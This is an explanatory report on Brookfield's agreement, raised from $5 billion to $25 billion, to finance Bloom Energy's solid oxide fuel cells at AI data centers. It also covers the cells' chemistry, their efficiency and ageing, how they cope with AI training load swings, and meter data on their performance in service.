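# Brookfield's agreement to finance Bloom Energy fuel cells for AI data centers

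## What Brookfield and Bloom agreed

On October 13, 2025, the investment firm Brookfield agreed to spend up to $5 billion installing fuel cells made by Bloom Energy, a California manufacturer, at AI data centers. A fuel cell turns fuel and air into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning the fuel. Bloom's usually run on natural gas. The cells are installed on site, so the data center's operator does not have to wait for the public grid to supply the power. On June 30, 2026, the companies raised the figure to $25 billion.

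Bloom Energy (2025) announced the original agreement on October 13, 2025. Some accounts wrongly date it to January 2026.

Both sums are very large relative to Bloom's revenue. The first was more than three times its 2024 revenue of $1.47 billion, and the second is about twelve times its 2025 revenue. Neither announcement included a purchase order, and most of the uncertainty about the deal is over how much of these sums will become orders.

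### The two companies

KR Sridhar co-founded Bloom in 2001 and still runs it. The company is based in San Jose, employs more than 2,000 people and makes its equipment in Fremont, California, and Newark, Delaware. Nearly all of its product revenue to date has come from one machine, the Energy Server, according to Bloom Energy's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Energy Server contains solid oxide fuel cells, which are ceramic devices that operate at high temperature. Bloom also makes an electrolyzer, which uses the same technology to produce hydrogen, but it has brought in very little revenue so far.

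A kilowatt is roughly what a small electric room heater draws. According to Bloom Energy's slides, one module of an Energy Server has a nameplate capacity (the most power its maker rates it to deliver) of 65 kilowatts, and a whole Energy Server has 325. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts. Bloom sells a 3.25 MW unit, which it calls a stamp, equivalent to ten Energy Servers. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor or 3,100 Energy Servers. These units all measure the rate at which energy is delivered. A machine that delivers one kilowatt for an hour has produced one kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household electricity bill.

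Bloom's counts of what it has installed are not very consistent. In the October 2025 announcement, Bloom put the total at 1.5 GW across more than 1,200 installations. The slides, with figures from early December, list more than 2.05 GW. Bloom is unlikely to have installed half a gigawatt in eight weeks, since its product revenue for the whole third quarter was $384 million. The October figure was probably out of date, or the two counts include different things. The annual report lists about 1,100 sites in nine countries.

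Bloom's finances help explain why it wanted a partner with money. Bloom Energy's *Form 10-Q* (2025) shows that the company had $595 million in cash at the end of September 2025 and an accumulated deficit (its net losses to date) of almost $4 billion. Bloom cannot easily pay for billions of dollars' worth of fuel cells itself and then wait years for customers to cover the cost through their electricity payments, so either the customer or a financier has to own them. Bloom's annual report lists its "ability to secure financiers to support customer financing needs" among the company's uncertainties.

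Demand for Bloom's fuel cells had grown quickly by then, after years in which most of the market did not want them. In an interview for Axios' *In the AI boom, this energy company is suddenly flying high* (2026), Sridhar recalled going from no direct contact with hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, to "pretty much every hyperscaler talking to us". This is a chief executive's account of his own company's sales prospects, and the talks may not lead to sales. But by October 2025 Bloom's customers already included the software company Oracle, the data center operator Equinix and the utility American Electric Power (AEP).

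Brookfield Asset Management, based in New York, manages more than $1 trillion, most of it for pension plans, endowments, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and private investors. It invests in power plants, real estate, telecommunications networks and similar assets that are expensive to build but then bring in a fairly steady income. Brookfield says it had invested over $100 billion in digital infrastructure before the Bloom deal. It owns more than 100 data center properties under brands that include Compass, Data4 and Ascenty, according to CoStar News' *Brookfield to invest $5 billion to deploy fuel cells at data centers* (2025). It is also a large electricity producer and has an agreement to supply Google with up to 3 GW of hydropower in the United States.

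Brookfield is involved in the deal both as a developer of data centers that need power and as an investor that finances power equipment for a return. The emphasis shifted from development in the October announcement to financing in the June one, which affects what the $25 billion might be spent on.

### Why the data centers are short of electricity

AI data centers use large amounts of power around the clock, and developers can build them faster than utilities can supply them with electricity. A new connection may need transmission lines and other grid upgrades, each with its own permits and its own wait for parts. New power plants face similar delays. According to Bloom's annual report, projects totaling 2,300 GW were waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2024, typically for several years. (These projects are generators, not data centers, and the figure is a better measure of delays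 in the connection process than of a power shortage.) Developers who order gas turbines instead may also wait years because of manufacturers' backlogs. The industry calls the wait between ordering an electricity supply and receiving it "time to power", and Bloom argues that generating power on site, on the customer's side of the utility meter, shortens it. Bloom benefits commercially from this account, so its version calls for some caution, but CoStar News described the same competition for power from the property side. Its example was the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers by BlackRock, Nvidia and Microsoft, which observers saw partly as a way to get sites with power. Forecasts of demand are less reliable. The October announcement cited unnamed "experts" for its forecast that American AI data centers would need more than 100 GW by 2035.

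### The terms of October 2025

The companies announced in October that Brookfield "will invest up to $5 billion to deploy Bloom's advanced fuel cell technology". Bloom was to become the "preferred onsite power provider" for Brookfield's "AI factories", the companies' name for large data centers built for AI. The two firms were already collaborating on the design of such sites around the world, and said they would announce one in Europe before the end of the year. The deal would also be the first investment under a new Brookfield strategy for AI infrastructure.

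"Up to" makes $5 billion a ceiling, so Brookfield could spend $500 million, or much less, and still be consistent with the announcement's wording. The announcement's headline omits the phrase and describes a "$5 Billion Strategic AI Infrastructure Partnership". CoStar's report three days later also omits it, saying that Brookfield had agreed to invest $5 billion.

The announcement calls Bloom "preferred", not "exclusive", so Brookfield stayed free to put turbines or engines at its sites, or to connect them to the grid. The phrase appears once, in the bullet points at the top of the announcement, and the companies did not define it. It might give Bloom the first chance to bid on each project, or it might mean only that Brookfield likes the product.

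Under the October terms, the $5 billion was to pay for installed equipment, not shares in Bloom. Bloom earns revenue from it only as fuel cells go to projects. If Brookfield had instead bought $5 billion of new shares, Bloom would have had the cash at once, to spend as it chose, and Brookfield would have owned part of the company. The arrangement appeals to Brookfield's clients because they would own equipment that earns money by supplying electricity, without having to bet on Bloom's share price.

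The companies did not publish a schedule, a minimum order, a price or the capacity they planned to install, and they did not name a customer. Five weeks later, Brookfield (2025) described the deal as a "$5 billion framework agreement" to install up to 1 GW of on-site power.

If Brookfield spent the full $5 billion and got the full gigawatt, it would pay $5,000 per kilowatt, or about $1.6 million for each 325-kilowatt Energy Server. The $5,000 figure gives a rough order of magnitude for what the parties had in mind, but it is not a reliable measure of Bloom's price. The $5 billion and the gigawatt are both maximums, and nothing links them, so Brookfield might reach one without the other. The money might also have to cover installation, gas connections and electrical equipment that Bloom does not make.

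The deal is called a "framework agreement", which in ordinary commercial use sets the general conditions under which two parties expect to do business. They then sign a separate contract for each order. A framework can be a real contract without obliging anyone to order anything. Some frameworks set minimum volumes, but neither the October announcement nor Brookfield's description in November includes a minimum.

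Bloom's annual report lists the Brookfield partnership among its forward-looking statements, meaning expectations that may not come true, alongside its partnership with the Korean firm SK ecoplant. This is weak evidence about how firm the commitment is, since listed companies attach such warnings to almost anything they say about the future, including binding contracts. Bloom's quarterly accounts show that at September 30, 2025, two weeks before the announcement, it had $5.9 million invested in "Fund JVs", joint ventures that Bloom and Brookfield co-own and that buy fuel cells from Bloom. It had no such investments at the end of 2024. The partnership therefore had a working mechanism before the announcement, which suggests that the October deal was more than publicity but does not show that Brookfield owed Bloom the rest of the $5 billion.

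### Brookfield's AI infrastructure fund

Brookfield formally launched the fund behind the deal, the Brookfield Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund, on November 19, 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, joined as partners. Brookfield called the Bloom agreement a "seed" investment for the fund.

Reports often give the size of this fund as $100 billion, and Bloom's own June 2026 announcement has it launching "with a target to deploy $100 billion". The fund itself is a tenth of that. Brookfield set out to raise $10 billion of equity, money that investors put in as owners. At the launch it had commitments for $5 billion from a group that included Brookfield itself, Nvidia and the Kuwaiti authority. The $100 billion is the value of the assets that Brookfield hopes to buy once it has added money from co-investors and a good deal of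 borrowing. (The $5 billion of commitments and the $5 billion for Bloom's fuel cells are separate sums that happen to match. One is money coming into the fund from its backers, to spend on anything within its remit; the other is a limit on spending for one purpose.)

Brookfield's *$100 Billion Investment Program to be Deployed* lists four areas for the fund: AI data centers, on-site power, computing equipment, and a looser category of related businesses and partnerships. Fuel cells compete with all of these for the fund's money. Brookfield also intends to favor investments with "highly creditworthy counterparties and contracted cash flows", which could matter more for a fuel cell project than the headline figure. It suggests that the fund will want a financially strong customer to sign a long contract for the electricity before it pays for the machines. If so, the pace of spending depends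 at least as much on customers as on Brookfield's enthusiasm for Bloom.

Nvidia is both an investor in the fund and a supplier to the things the fund will buy. The data centers are to follow mainly an Nvidia reference design, and Radiant, a cloud computing company that Brookfield set up at the same time, is to build on Nvidia chips. Some of Nvidia's money may therefore come back to it as sales. Suppliers in this industry commonly help finance their customers, and doing so is not improper, but it makes Nvidia's investment a less independent endorsement than an outside investor's would be.

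The size of Nvidia's contribution stayed private for ten months. In September 2026, the Chinese financial outlet 金融界 reported in *英伟达(NVDA.US)再加码AI基建 向Brookfield(BAM.US)全球AI基金投入20亿美元 后者拟募资100亿美元* (2026), citing an investor document, that Nvidia had put in $2 billion, a fifth of the fund's target, which was still $10 billion. The report had no new total for the money raised, so the $5 billion from the launch is the last figure Brookfield itself announced. Brookfield also plans to raise about $50 billion over two years for its whole infrastructure business, and AI is part of all its strategies, so the fund may not be the only source of money for AI projects.

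### The increase to $25 billion

On June 30, 2026, Bloom Energy (2026) and Brookfield announced what they called a fivefold expansion, to $25 billion. They also changed their description of Brookfield's commitment, from a plan to "invest up to $5 billion" in deploying Bloom's fuel cells, announced in October 2025, to a "framework to finance power projects for AI infrastructure."

The announcement no longer says "up to", but "framework" similarly leaves room for a smaller total. "Finance" is broader than "invest" because it covers lending as well as owning, and "power projects for AI infrastructure" need not be fuel cell projects. The next sentence of the announcement narrows this somewhat, saying the added funding "will help grow the fuel cell partnership globally". Aman Joshi of Bloom and Sikander Rashid of Brookfield also spoke of a "commitment", which Rashid called "our commitment with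 Bloom Energy". The most likely reading is that most of the money is meant for Bloom's fuel cells and that Brookfield kept some room for the other things a power project needs. The companies' wording does not establish that all $25 billion will become Bloom revenue.

The June announcement is in some ways less detailed than the one it replaced. It gives no capacity figure, though $25 billion would correspond to 5 GW at the ratio implied in 2025. That figure is a calculation, not a term of the deal. The announcement also omits the phrase "preferred onsite power provider" and does not mention the European site. The companies again gave no timetable or minimum, and they did not disclose how much of the original $5 billion Brookfield had spent.

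Bloom's sales put a rough limit on that last number. Its revenue from all customers was about $770 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, based on its full-year and nine-month figures, and it reported $1,065 million for the second quarter of 2026. Unless the quarter in between was several times larger than either, Brookfield cannot have bought anything close to $5 billion of Bloom equipment by the end of June. Brookfield therefore raised the ceiling well before deliveries came near it.

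The increase still matters, because large projects take time to arrange and a developer negotiating for hundreds of megawatts will want to know that a financier is ready to pay for them. Orders can also run far ahead of deliveries. The companies attributed the increase to strong demand from hyperscalers and AI developers, and Joshi pointed to "recently announced large-scale deals". Still, the $25 billion is best read as the two companies' view of how much business might come, and both have an interest in that business.

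The new figure is two and a half times the equity that Brookfield is trying to raise for the fund and a quarter of the total assets it hopes to buy. Even if the fund bought nothing else, most of the money would have to come from co-investors, lenders or other parts of Brookfield.

Brookfield has since agreed, along with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and KKR, to work with Nvidia on finding $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Gillespie (2026) reported the August 2026 agreement in Fortune. The deals will use computing equipment as collateral for new debt. They are separate from Brookfield's framework with Bloom and do not add to the $25 billion.

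## How the fuel cells turn gas into electricity

Most of the money Brookfield spends on fuel cells, which could reach $25 billion, will buy Bloom's 325-kilowatt Energy Servers. Each server contains thousands of thin ceramic cells. How a single cell behaves largely determines how much gas a data center has to buy, how soon the equipment wears out and how well it meets the power demands of AI computing.

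### From pipeline gas to electric current

Natural gas is mostly methane (CH₄), with traces of sulfur, some of which gas companies add so that people can smell leaks. Sulfur binds to the nickel in a fuel cell and stops the nickel from working as a catalyst, so the gas first passes through a bed of adsorbent that traps the sulfur. The beds fill up in time, and replacing them is part of the routine maintenance that Bloom Energy describes in its annual report.

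The methane then reacts with steam over hot nickel, a process called steam reforming:

CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

Reforming methane with steam produces hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which react much more readily in a fuel cell than methane does. Some of the carbon monoxide then reacts with steam to make carbon dioxide and more hydrogen. Cooler types of fuel cell need separate equipment for these reactions, but solid oxide cells are hot enough to reform methane internally. Bloom counts the lack of an external reformer among its advantages over other fuel cells. The cells produce more steam than reforming consumes, so the system can reuse some of it for reforming. Bloom Energy's (2026) February data sheet for the Energy Server lists no water use in normal operation.

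A cell has three working layers: a porous cathode in contact with air, a dense ceramic electrolyte, and a porous anode in contact with the fuel. At the cathode, oxygen from the air takes up electrons and becomes oxide ions:

O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻

The ions then cross the electrolyte. This is usually zirconia with some yttrium or scandium mixed in, which leaves gaps in the crystal where oxygen would otherwise sit, and the ions hop from gap to gap. The electrolyte blocks nitrogen and hardly conducts electrons at all. On the far side, the ions react with the fuel and give up their electrons:

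H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻

CO + O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2e⁻

Because the electrons cannot go back through the ceramic, they have to return to the cathode through an outside circuit, and that flow is the electric current. Panati, in *On-Site Power Using Solid Oxide Fuel Cells*, the Bloom slides that also give the machine's sizes, combines the reforming and anode steps into one half-reaction for methane:

CH₄ + 4O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2H₂O + 8e⁻

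Adding the cathode's half-reaction gives CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O, the same overall reaction as in a gas stove. The cell produces as much carbon dioxide from each unit of gas as a flame does, but it converts much of the energy directly into electricity instead of releasing it all as heat.

Oxide ions move fast enough to be useful only at high temperature. Bloom Energy's brochure *Energy Server SOFC System with integrated Heat Capture* gives the internal temperature as around 800 °C, and ORNL's *Bloom Energy*, the company's entry in a US national laboratory's catalog, puts it above 800 °C. The cells' waste heat keeps them at this temperature, and reforming absorbs some of the surplus. But ceramics crack if they heat unevenly, and a stack of flat cells takes about an hour to warm up from cold, so operators have good reason to leave the machines running.

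### Why one cell gives less than a volt

The voltage of a cell is the energy that the reaction can give to each unit of charge. At 800 °C, one mole of hydrogen reacting with oxygen makes about 189 kilojoules available as electrical work, and it sends two moles of electrons around the circuit. Dividing the energy by the charge gives about 0.98 volts. This is the standard voltage, E₀, which applies when each gas is at atmospheric pressure. The Nernst equation corrects it for the gases actually in the cell:

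E = E₀ + (RT/2F) × ln[p(H₂) × √p(O₂) / p(H₂O)]

Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, F the charge on a mole of electrons, and each p the pressure of one gas in atmospheres. At 800 °C, RT/2F is about 0.046 volts. Hydrogen turns to steam as the fuel flows along the cell, so the fraction inside the logarithm shrinks. With ordinary air at the cathode, E is about 0.94 volts at the point where half the hydrogen is gone and 0.86 volts where 85% is gone. (Nearly dry hydrogen can give 1.1 volts, but only while the cell is delivering no current.)

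Drawing a current lowers the voltage further:

V = E − iR − η(cathode) − η(anode)

The iR term, current times resistance, comes mostly from moving ions through the electrolyte, which is why manufacturers make that layer thin. The two η terms are losses at the electrodes. Part of that loss comes from starting the reactions, though this is small at 800 °C, and the rest occurs at high currents, when gas cannot diffuse through the pores fast enough. After these losses, the cell produces about 0.8 volts, which is typical of this kind of cell but is not a Bloom specification.

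Voltage also determines efficiency. If all the energy in methane went to the eight electrons it releases, the cell would produce 1.04 volts, based on the lower heating value (explained below). A cell at 0.8 volts converts about 77% of the energy in the fuel it uses. It cannot safely use all of the fuel, because an anode without fuel starts to oxidize. If it uses 85%, the efficiency is about 65%, and fans, pumps and power electronics reduce that by a few percentage points. Bloom's figures for a new machine are in this range, so they are plausible on the chemistry alone.

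### From one cell to a hundred megawatts

A cell carrying 30 amperes at 0.8 volts would deliver 24 watts, enough for two or three LED bulbs. To get useful power, manufacturers pile up cells, separated by metal plates called interconnects. The plates wire the cells in series, so their voltages add. The pile, called a stack, is the part that wears out. Bloom assembles stacks into columns, and columns into the 65-kilowatt module, which would need about 2,700 cells of this size.

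Modules are grouped into Energy Servers, Energy Servers into stamps, and eight stamps into what Bloom calls a power block, which supplies about 25 MW. A 100 MW site needs four of these blocks, or roughly 308 Energy Servers, which would contain about four million cells in total. Each Energy Server is nine meters long and weighs 13 metric tons.

A 100 MW site is no more efficient than a single Energy Server, because each cell works just as it would alone. Having many modules does make the site more tolerant of faults. According to Bloom's annual report, technicians can replace one module while the rest of the system stays online, so a failed module takes 65 kilowatts offline.

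### Efficiency and the gas bill

Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that comes out as electricity, and that energy can be measured in two ways. The higher heating value includes the heat that steam in the exhaust would release if it condensed, while the lower heating value leaves it out. For natural gas, the lower value is about 10% smaller, so the same machine's efficiency is higher when calculated with it. Both measures are valid, but American suppliers bill for gas by its higher heating value, so a buyer needs the efficiency based on that value to work out a gas bill.

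Bloom advertises efficiency on the lower heating value. Its data sheet gives a range of 65% to 53% on that basis, after subtracting the machine's own consumption. The sheet also gives the heat rate, the fuel needed for each kilowatt-hour, on the higher heating value: 5,811 to 7,127 British thermal units (Btu). One kilowatt-hour is 3,412 Btu, so:

heat rate (Btu per kWh) = 3,412 / efficiency

Dividing the 3,412 Btu in a kilowatt-hour by the 5,811 Btu of gas used to generate it gives 58.7%, the machine's best efficiency on the higher heating value. That is 0.903 times the advertised 65%, which is based on the lower heating value. The same ratio holds at the other end of the range, so 54% on the lower heating value is about 48.8% on the higher.

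The 54% matters because it is Bloom's figure for the average over a machine's life. The slides give 60% for a new machine and 54% for the lifetime average, without stating the heating value. It is probably the lower one. The range on the data sheet fits that reading, and so do the carbon dioxide emissions that Bloom pairs with 54% in a 2024 white paper. (The slides' own carbon dioxide figure is too low for 54% on the lower heating value and fits a new machine better.)

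A 100 MW site running at full output all year produces 876 million kilowatt-hours. At an efficiency of 48.8%, based on the higher heating value, each kilowatt-hour takes about 6,990 Btu of gas. The site would therefore use 6.12 trillion Btu a year, which is nearly 6 billion cubic feet, or 16 million cubic feet a day. In its white paper, Bloom assumes that an AI data center pays $9.50 per million Btu for delivered gas, which would make the bill about $58 million a year. A buyer who thought the 54% efficiency was based on the higher heating value would underestimate the annual bill by more than $5 million.

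| Bloom's figure | Efficiency, lower heating value | Efficiency, higher heating value | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Gas for 100 MW over a year (trillion Btu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sheet, best | 65% | 58.7% | 5,811 | 5.09 |
| Slides, new machine | 60% | 54.2% | 6,295 | 5.51 |
| Slides, lifetime average | 54% | 48.8% | 6,990 | 6.12 |
| Data sheet, worst | 53% | 47.9% | 7,127 | 6.24 |

All four efficiencies are Bloom's own claims. *Energy Server 5* (2016), the company's data sheet for a 200-kilowatt predecessor, lists the same range, 65% to 53% on the lower heating value, and the same heat rate. Either efficiency has barely changed in ten years or the range is wide enough to cover several generations of the product. The newer sheet's "total efficiency" above 90% includes exhaust heat, so it is relevant only where the customer can use that heat, for example to run chillers.

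### What happens as the cells age

At 800 °C the materials in a cell slowly change. Nickel grains in the anode merge into larger ones, which leaves less surface for the reaction. Carbon from the methane can settle on the nickel, and any sulfur that gets past the adsorbent poisons it. If part of the anode runs short of fuel, the nickel oxidizes and swells, which can crack the layer. The cathode can react with the electrolyte. The interconnects, which have hot air on one side and fuel on the other, corrode.

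Most of this damage either increases the cell's resistance or makes the electrodes work less well, and both lower the voltage. If the voltage drops by a tenth, from 0.80 to 0.72 volts, and the operator keeps the current the same, the cells consume as much gas as before, but a 325-kilowatt Energy Server produces only about 292 kilowatts. Each kilowatt-hour therefore takes 11% more gas. The operator can restore the full 325 kilowatts by drawing at least 11% more current, but this uses correspondingly more gas, produces more waste heat and lowers the voltage a little further. Spare modules avoid the loss of output but require buying more equipment. The stacks eventually need replacing, and Bloom's service agreements include periodic replacement.

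Efficiency at the end of a stack's life is lower than the lifetime average. If it fell in a straight line from 60% and averaged 54%, it would be 48% when the stack was removed, all on the lower heating value. The machine would then need 25% more gas per kilowatt-hour than when it was new. The data sheet's range goes no lower than 53%, but the sheet calls its figures "cumulative" efficiency without defining the term. If it means the average since installation, a cumulative figure of 53% is compatible with a final efficiency of 48%.

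Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom’s Fuel Cells Work as Claimed* argues that data center operators would probably need more gas, more fuel cells and more frequent replacements than they typically plan for. Hunterbrook, a publisher tied to a fund that was betting against Bloom's shares, stood to gain if investors believed this. Falling voltage does lead to all three effects, but their size is disputed and depends on how fast the cells age in the field. Bloom says its current generation of modules lasts more than five years on average, up from 1.9 years for the first generation.

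### Keeping up with AI computing

Training an AI model puts an unusual load on a power supply because thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, calculate in lockstep, pause to exchange results and start again. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common Nvidia GPU's power draw falls by 80% within milliseconds when the chip pauses. The paper estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might drop from 35 MW to 7 MW and back, and such swings can come every few seconds. A fast gas turbine, by comparison, can change its output by perhaps 10 to 20 MW in a minute.

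*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes three shapes of power swing: brief dips while GPUs synchronize, bursts of work with short idle gaps, and a sustained square wave. It also describes faster ripples, of 5 to 30 cycles a second, on top of these slower swings. Answering users' questions with a finished model generally produces a smoother load than training, so the swings are worst at sites that do a lot of training. Bloom Energy puts the swings at 50 to 100 MW for a whole data center, citing its own tests, with peaks that could reach 150% of the power provisioned.

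Fuel cells cannot follow such swings on their own. The electrochemical reaction responds almost at once, but only while there is fuel at the anode, and pumps and valves take time to deliver more. *Techniques for Efficiently Handling Power Surges in Fuel Cell Powered Data Centers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) models a server rack whose demand rises from 5.6 to 10.3 kilowatts over one minute. The fuel already in the system covers the increase up to 6.3 kilowatts. After that, supply lags behind demand until a minute and a half after the rise began. Covering the gap takes 91 kilojoules of stored energy, about what a kettle uses in 45 seconds. The model resembles a cooler type of fuel cell with a separate fuel processor, so the exact times do not apply to Bloom's machines, but both are limited by how fast fuel can be delivered.

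Heat is a second limit. Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, conclude that solid oxide systems heat up and cool down too slowly for rapid changes in power and work best at a steady or slowly changing output. Bloom partly disagrees. Its white paper, *Load Following Solid Oxide Fuel Cell* (2024), acknowledges that customers had mostly used the machines for steady power, but says they can now ramp up and down because of five years of work on the stacks and surrounding equipment.

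Bloom puts supercapacitors next to the fuel cells to handle the fastest swings in load. A supercapacitor stores charge on the surface of its electrodes, without a chemical reaction, so it can release power almost instantly and withstand far more charge cycles than a battery, but it holds little energy for its size. When the load jumps, the supercapacitors supply the difference while the fuel flow increases, and the fuel cells then recharge them.

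Bloom's white paper describes a test of one Energy Server in which a bank of resistors imitated AI servers. The load stepped from 40% to 100% of capacity, and the output met the usual standards for power quality. At the rate Bloom gives, 2,000% of capacity per minute, that rise would take 1.8 seconds, although the company calls it instantaneous. The power draw of real GPUs changes faster than that. The slides show a more demanding pattern, recorded under a customer's AI load, with 45 seconds at 90% of capacity followed by nine seconds at 10%.

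The average load in that pattern is about 77% of capacity. If the fuel cells of a 100 MW site stayed at that level, the supercapacitors would have to supply 13 MW for 45 seconds and then absorb 67 MW for nine seconds. That would take about 170 kilowatt-hours of storage, as much as the batteries of two or three electric cars hold. At the $20,000 per kilowatt-hour that Li and colleagues used, the storage would cost a little over $3 million, compared with $500 million for 100 MW of equipment at the rough price implied by Brookfield's first agreement.

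Wear could be a bigger issue than cost. Bloom's annual report says the supercapacitors last more than a million cycles. A site that trained without a break would repeat a 54-second pattern 584,000 times a year, reaching a million cycles in under two years. In the power trace that Jensen and colleagues used, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds, which would add up to a million cycles in about eight months. The supercapacitors may last longer, because a million is Bloom's minimum and shallow cycles may do less damage than deep ones. Even so, a buyer has reason to ask who pays to replace the supercapacitors as well as the stacks.

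The annual report also claims that the Energy Server responds to AI loads at least twice as fast as turbines and engines, and instantaneously with supercapacitors. The instantaneous response comes more from the supercapacitors than from the fuel cells. According to *AI and Data Center Energy Demands*, a sponsored article in Data Center Frontier, fuel cells react within seconds, and supercapacitors shorten that to milliseconds. A competitor could also pair supercapacitors with a turbine, though a slower generator would need more of them.

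Data centers can also smooth the load before it reaches the generator. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives GPUs dummy calculations during pauses, which eliminated the power pulses from training on a very large cluster. Jensen and colleagues object that this wastes energy and stops working if the software fails. Their prototype, which uses filters and batteries at the rack instead, spread an 80% drop in load over tens of seconds. Lithium-ion batteries for the whole site are another option. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) puts their response time at about 100 milliseconds, fast enough for most AI training. Bloom's speed becomes less valuable to data centers as they do more of this smoothing themselves.

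### Direct current at 800 volts

Fuel cells produce direct current (DC), which flows one way, and computer chips run on DC. But the grid and most data center wiring carry alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. In an ordinary installation, an inverter therefore converts the fuel cells' output to AC, and power supplies in the racks convert it back to DC, losing some energy each time.

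Nvidia wants new data centers to distribute power as DC at 800 volts, mainly because racks use more and more power. Current is power divided by voltage, so a one-megawatt rack would need about 18,500 amperes at the 54 volts that racks use internally today, but only 1,250 at 800 volts. Lower current allows thinner cables and produces less heat. Nvidia says 800-volt DC carries 85% more power than 415-volt AC through the same conductor and needs 45% less copper.

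This suits Bloom because a fuel cell system can supply 800-volt DC without an inverter. Bloom claims in its slides that, compared with a turbine feeding the same data center through AC equipment, its system has 7% to 10% better efficiency, 35% lower capital cost and ten times the availability. It doesn't show how it calculated these figures. The annual report and the slides describe DC versions, but the February 2026 data sheet lists only AC outputs, at 400 to 480 volts.

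Demand for the DC version is also some way off. *800 VDC Architecture*, an Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes AC as still the default and 800-volt DC as an additional option, with pilot projects to follow over the next year. The first step is a "power rack", due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026, which converts ordinary AC to 800-volt DC beside the computers. Operators can therefore install 800-volt racks in a building wired for AC, where Bloom's fuel cells would still need their inverters. The power rack's capacitors smooth the load, but they store only enough energy for about 65 milliseconds at full power, so swings that last for seconds would still reach the batteries, supercapacitors or fuel cells upstream.

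## How the fuel cells have performed in service

Outsiders can check Bloom's claims about its fuel cells against meter readings from more than 200 sites. Most of those sites have produced less electricity than Bloom typically guarantees. The record on efficiency and stack life is harder to interpret, partly because Bloom and its critics average the readings in different ways.

### What Bloom has promised

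Bloom negotiates each contract separately, and since 2021 its regular filings have not disclosed the performance levels it guarantees. Hunterbrook reconstructed the usual terms from older filings, a technical note and a purchase order that Fresno County, California, signed in 2025. Bloom has typically guaranteed that a system will deliver 95% of its nameplate capacity, measured over a year. Its older contracts typically guaranteed 52% efficiency, based on the fuel's lower heating value, and the Fresno County order guarantees 54%.

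The Fresno guarantee applies to cumulative efficiency, the average since installation. If this is below 54% at the end of a calendar year, Bloom owes the county damages. If it is below 50%, Bloom has 90 days to repair or replace the system. On the higher heating value, which government meters use, these thresholds are 48.8% and 45.2%. Bloom also gives 54% as its machines' lifetime average, so a machine that ages as the company expects would only just meet the 54% threshold by the time its stacks need replacing.

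Bloom's statements about stack life are expectations, not guarantees. In its 2018 prospectus, Bloom told investors that early stacks had typically lasted 12 to 18 months, and that from 2017 onward it expected an average of more than five years between replacements.

The company also reports availability of roughly 99.9% for systems installed after 2020. Availability usually means the share of the time that a machine is able to run, so 99.9% allows about nine hours of downtime a year. It doesn't measure how much electricity the machine produces. An Energy Server with worn cells that delivers 273 kilowatts all year, out of a rated 325, has an availability of 100% by this definition and an output of 84%. If one of its five modules fails, the server keeps running at 80%. (Some power producers count partial losses of output as downtime. If Bloom does too, its 99.9% is a much stronger claim.)

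Sridhar told investors in October 2026 that Bloom's redundant design is always on and removes the need for backup generators, according to the Chinese financial journalist 董 in *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！”AI缺电焦虑引爆业绩，“储能妖股”Bloom Energy Q3营收狂飙138%*. Redundancy covers the failure of individual modules, but the site still needs enough machines to carry its load once all the cells have aged.

### The dispute of 2019

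In September 2019, Hindenburg Research, a firm that bet against the shares of companies it criticized, challenged Bloom's figures for how long its stacks last. According to Hunterbrook, Hindenburg calculated from California's meter data that units installed after 2016 would need new stacks in under three years. This was a projection, because those units had been metered for a median of 32 months.

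Bloom replied that the fuel cells it shipped from 2016 to 2018 had an average life of 4.8 to 5.2 years. It also published a technical note in which the median time to replacement rose from 1.9 years for machines from 2011 to 4.7 years for those from 2015. These figures must also have been at least partly projections, because in September 2019 nothing shipped in 2016 was four years old, and only a machine from the first weeks of 2015 could have run for 4.7 years.

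In the technical note, Bloom also objected to the use of New York's meter data, which Hindenburg had relied on too. Metering there can start 15 to 538 days after a machine is switched on, so it can miss the machine's most efficient period. A few sites have gas boosters or backup batteries that lower the measured efficiency by a percentage point or two. Bloom's broadest objection was that critics should look at cumulative efficiency, since a single day's reading is a poor guide to whether a machine is meeting its guarantee. All three objections matter for the larger study that followed.

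### Hunterbrook's meter data

Hunterbrook published that study in late July 2026. Its affiliated fund was betting against Bloom's shares, but the readings come from governments, regulators and state-owned utilities, and others can check them. Bloom did not respond to Hunterbrook's requests for comment.

| Source of readings | Coverage | Efficiency, higher heating value | Output, share of nameplate capacity |
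|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 37 systems, 2014–2025 | 52.0% at first, then a loss of 2.4 points a year | About 90% in the first year, about 80% in the last |
| Delaware | One fleet of about 30 MW, 156 months | 52% falling to 44%; with new machines in 2019, 52% falling to 47% | 86% on average |
| California | 234 projects, about 92 MW, mostly 2012–2023 | 55.6% in the first three months, 47.9% in the fifth year | 84% for the median project |
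| South Korea | Four plants, about 43 MW, opened 2019–2022 | 51% falling to 46% at two plants, 58% falling to 52% at a third | Between 77% and 90% in the latest readings |
| US federal filings | 126 plants, about 245 MW, 2011–2025 | 51% when new, about 47% within two years | Below 95% at 110 of the 111 plants with reliable data |

These five tests are not independent, because the federal filings cover some of the same plants as the state programs. The federal data also omit the manufacturer's name, so Hunterbrook had to identify Bloom's plants from other records.

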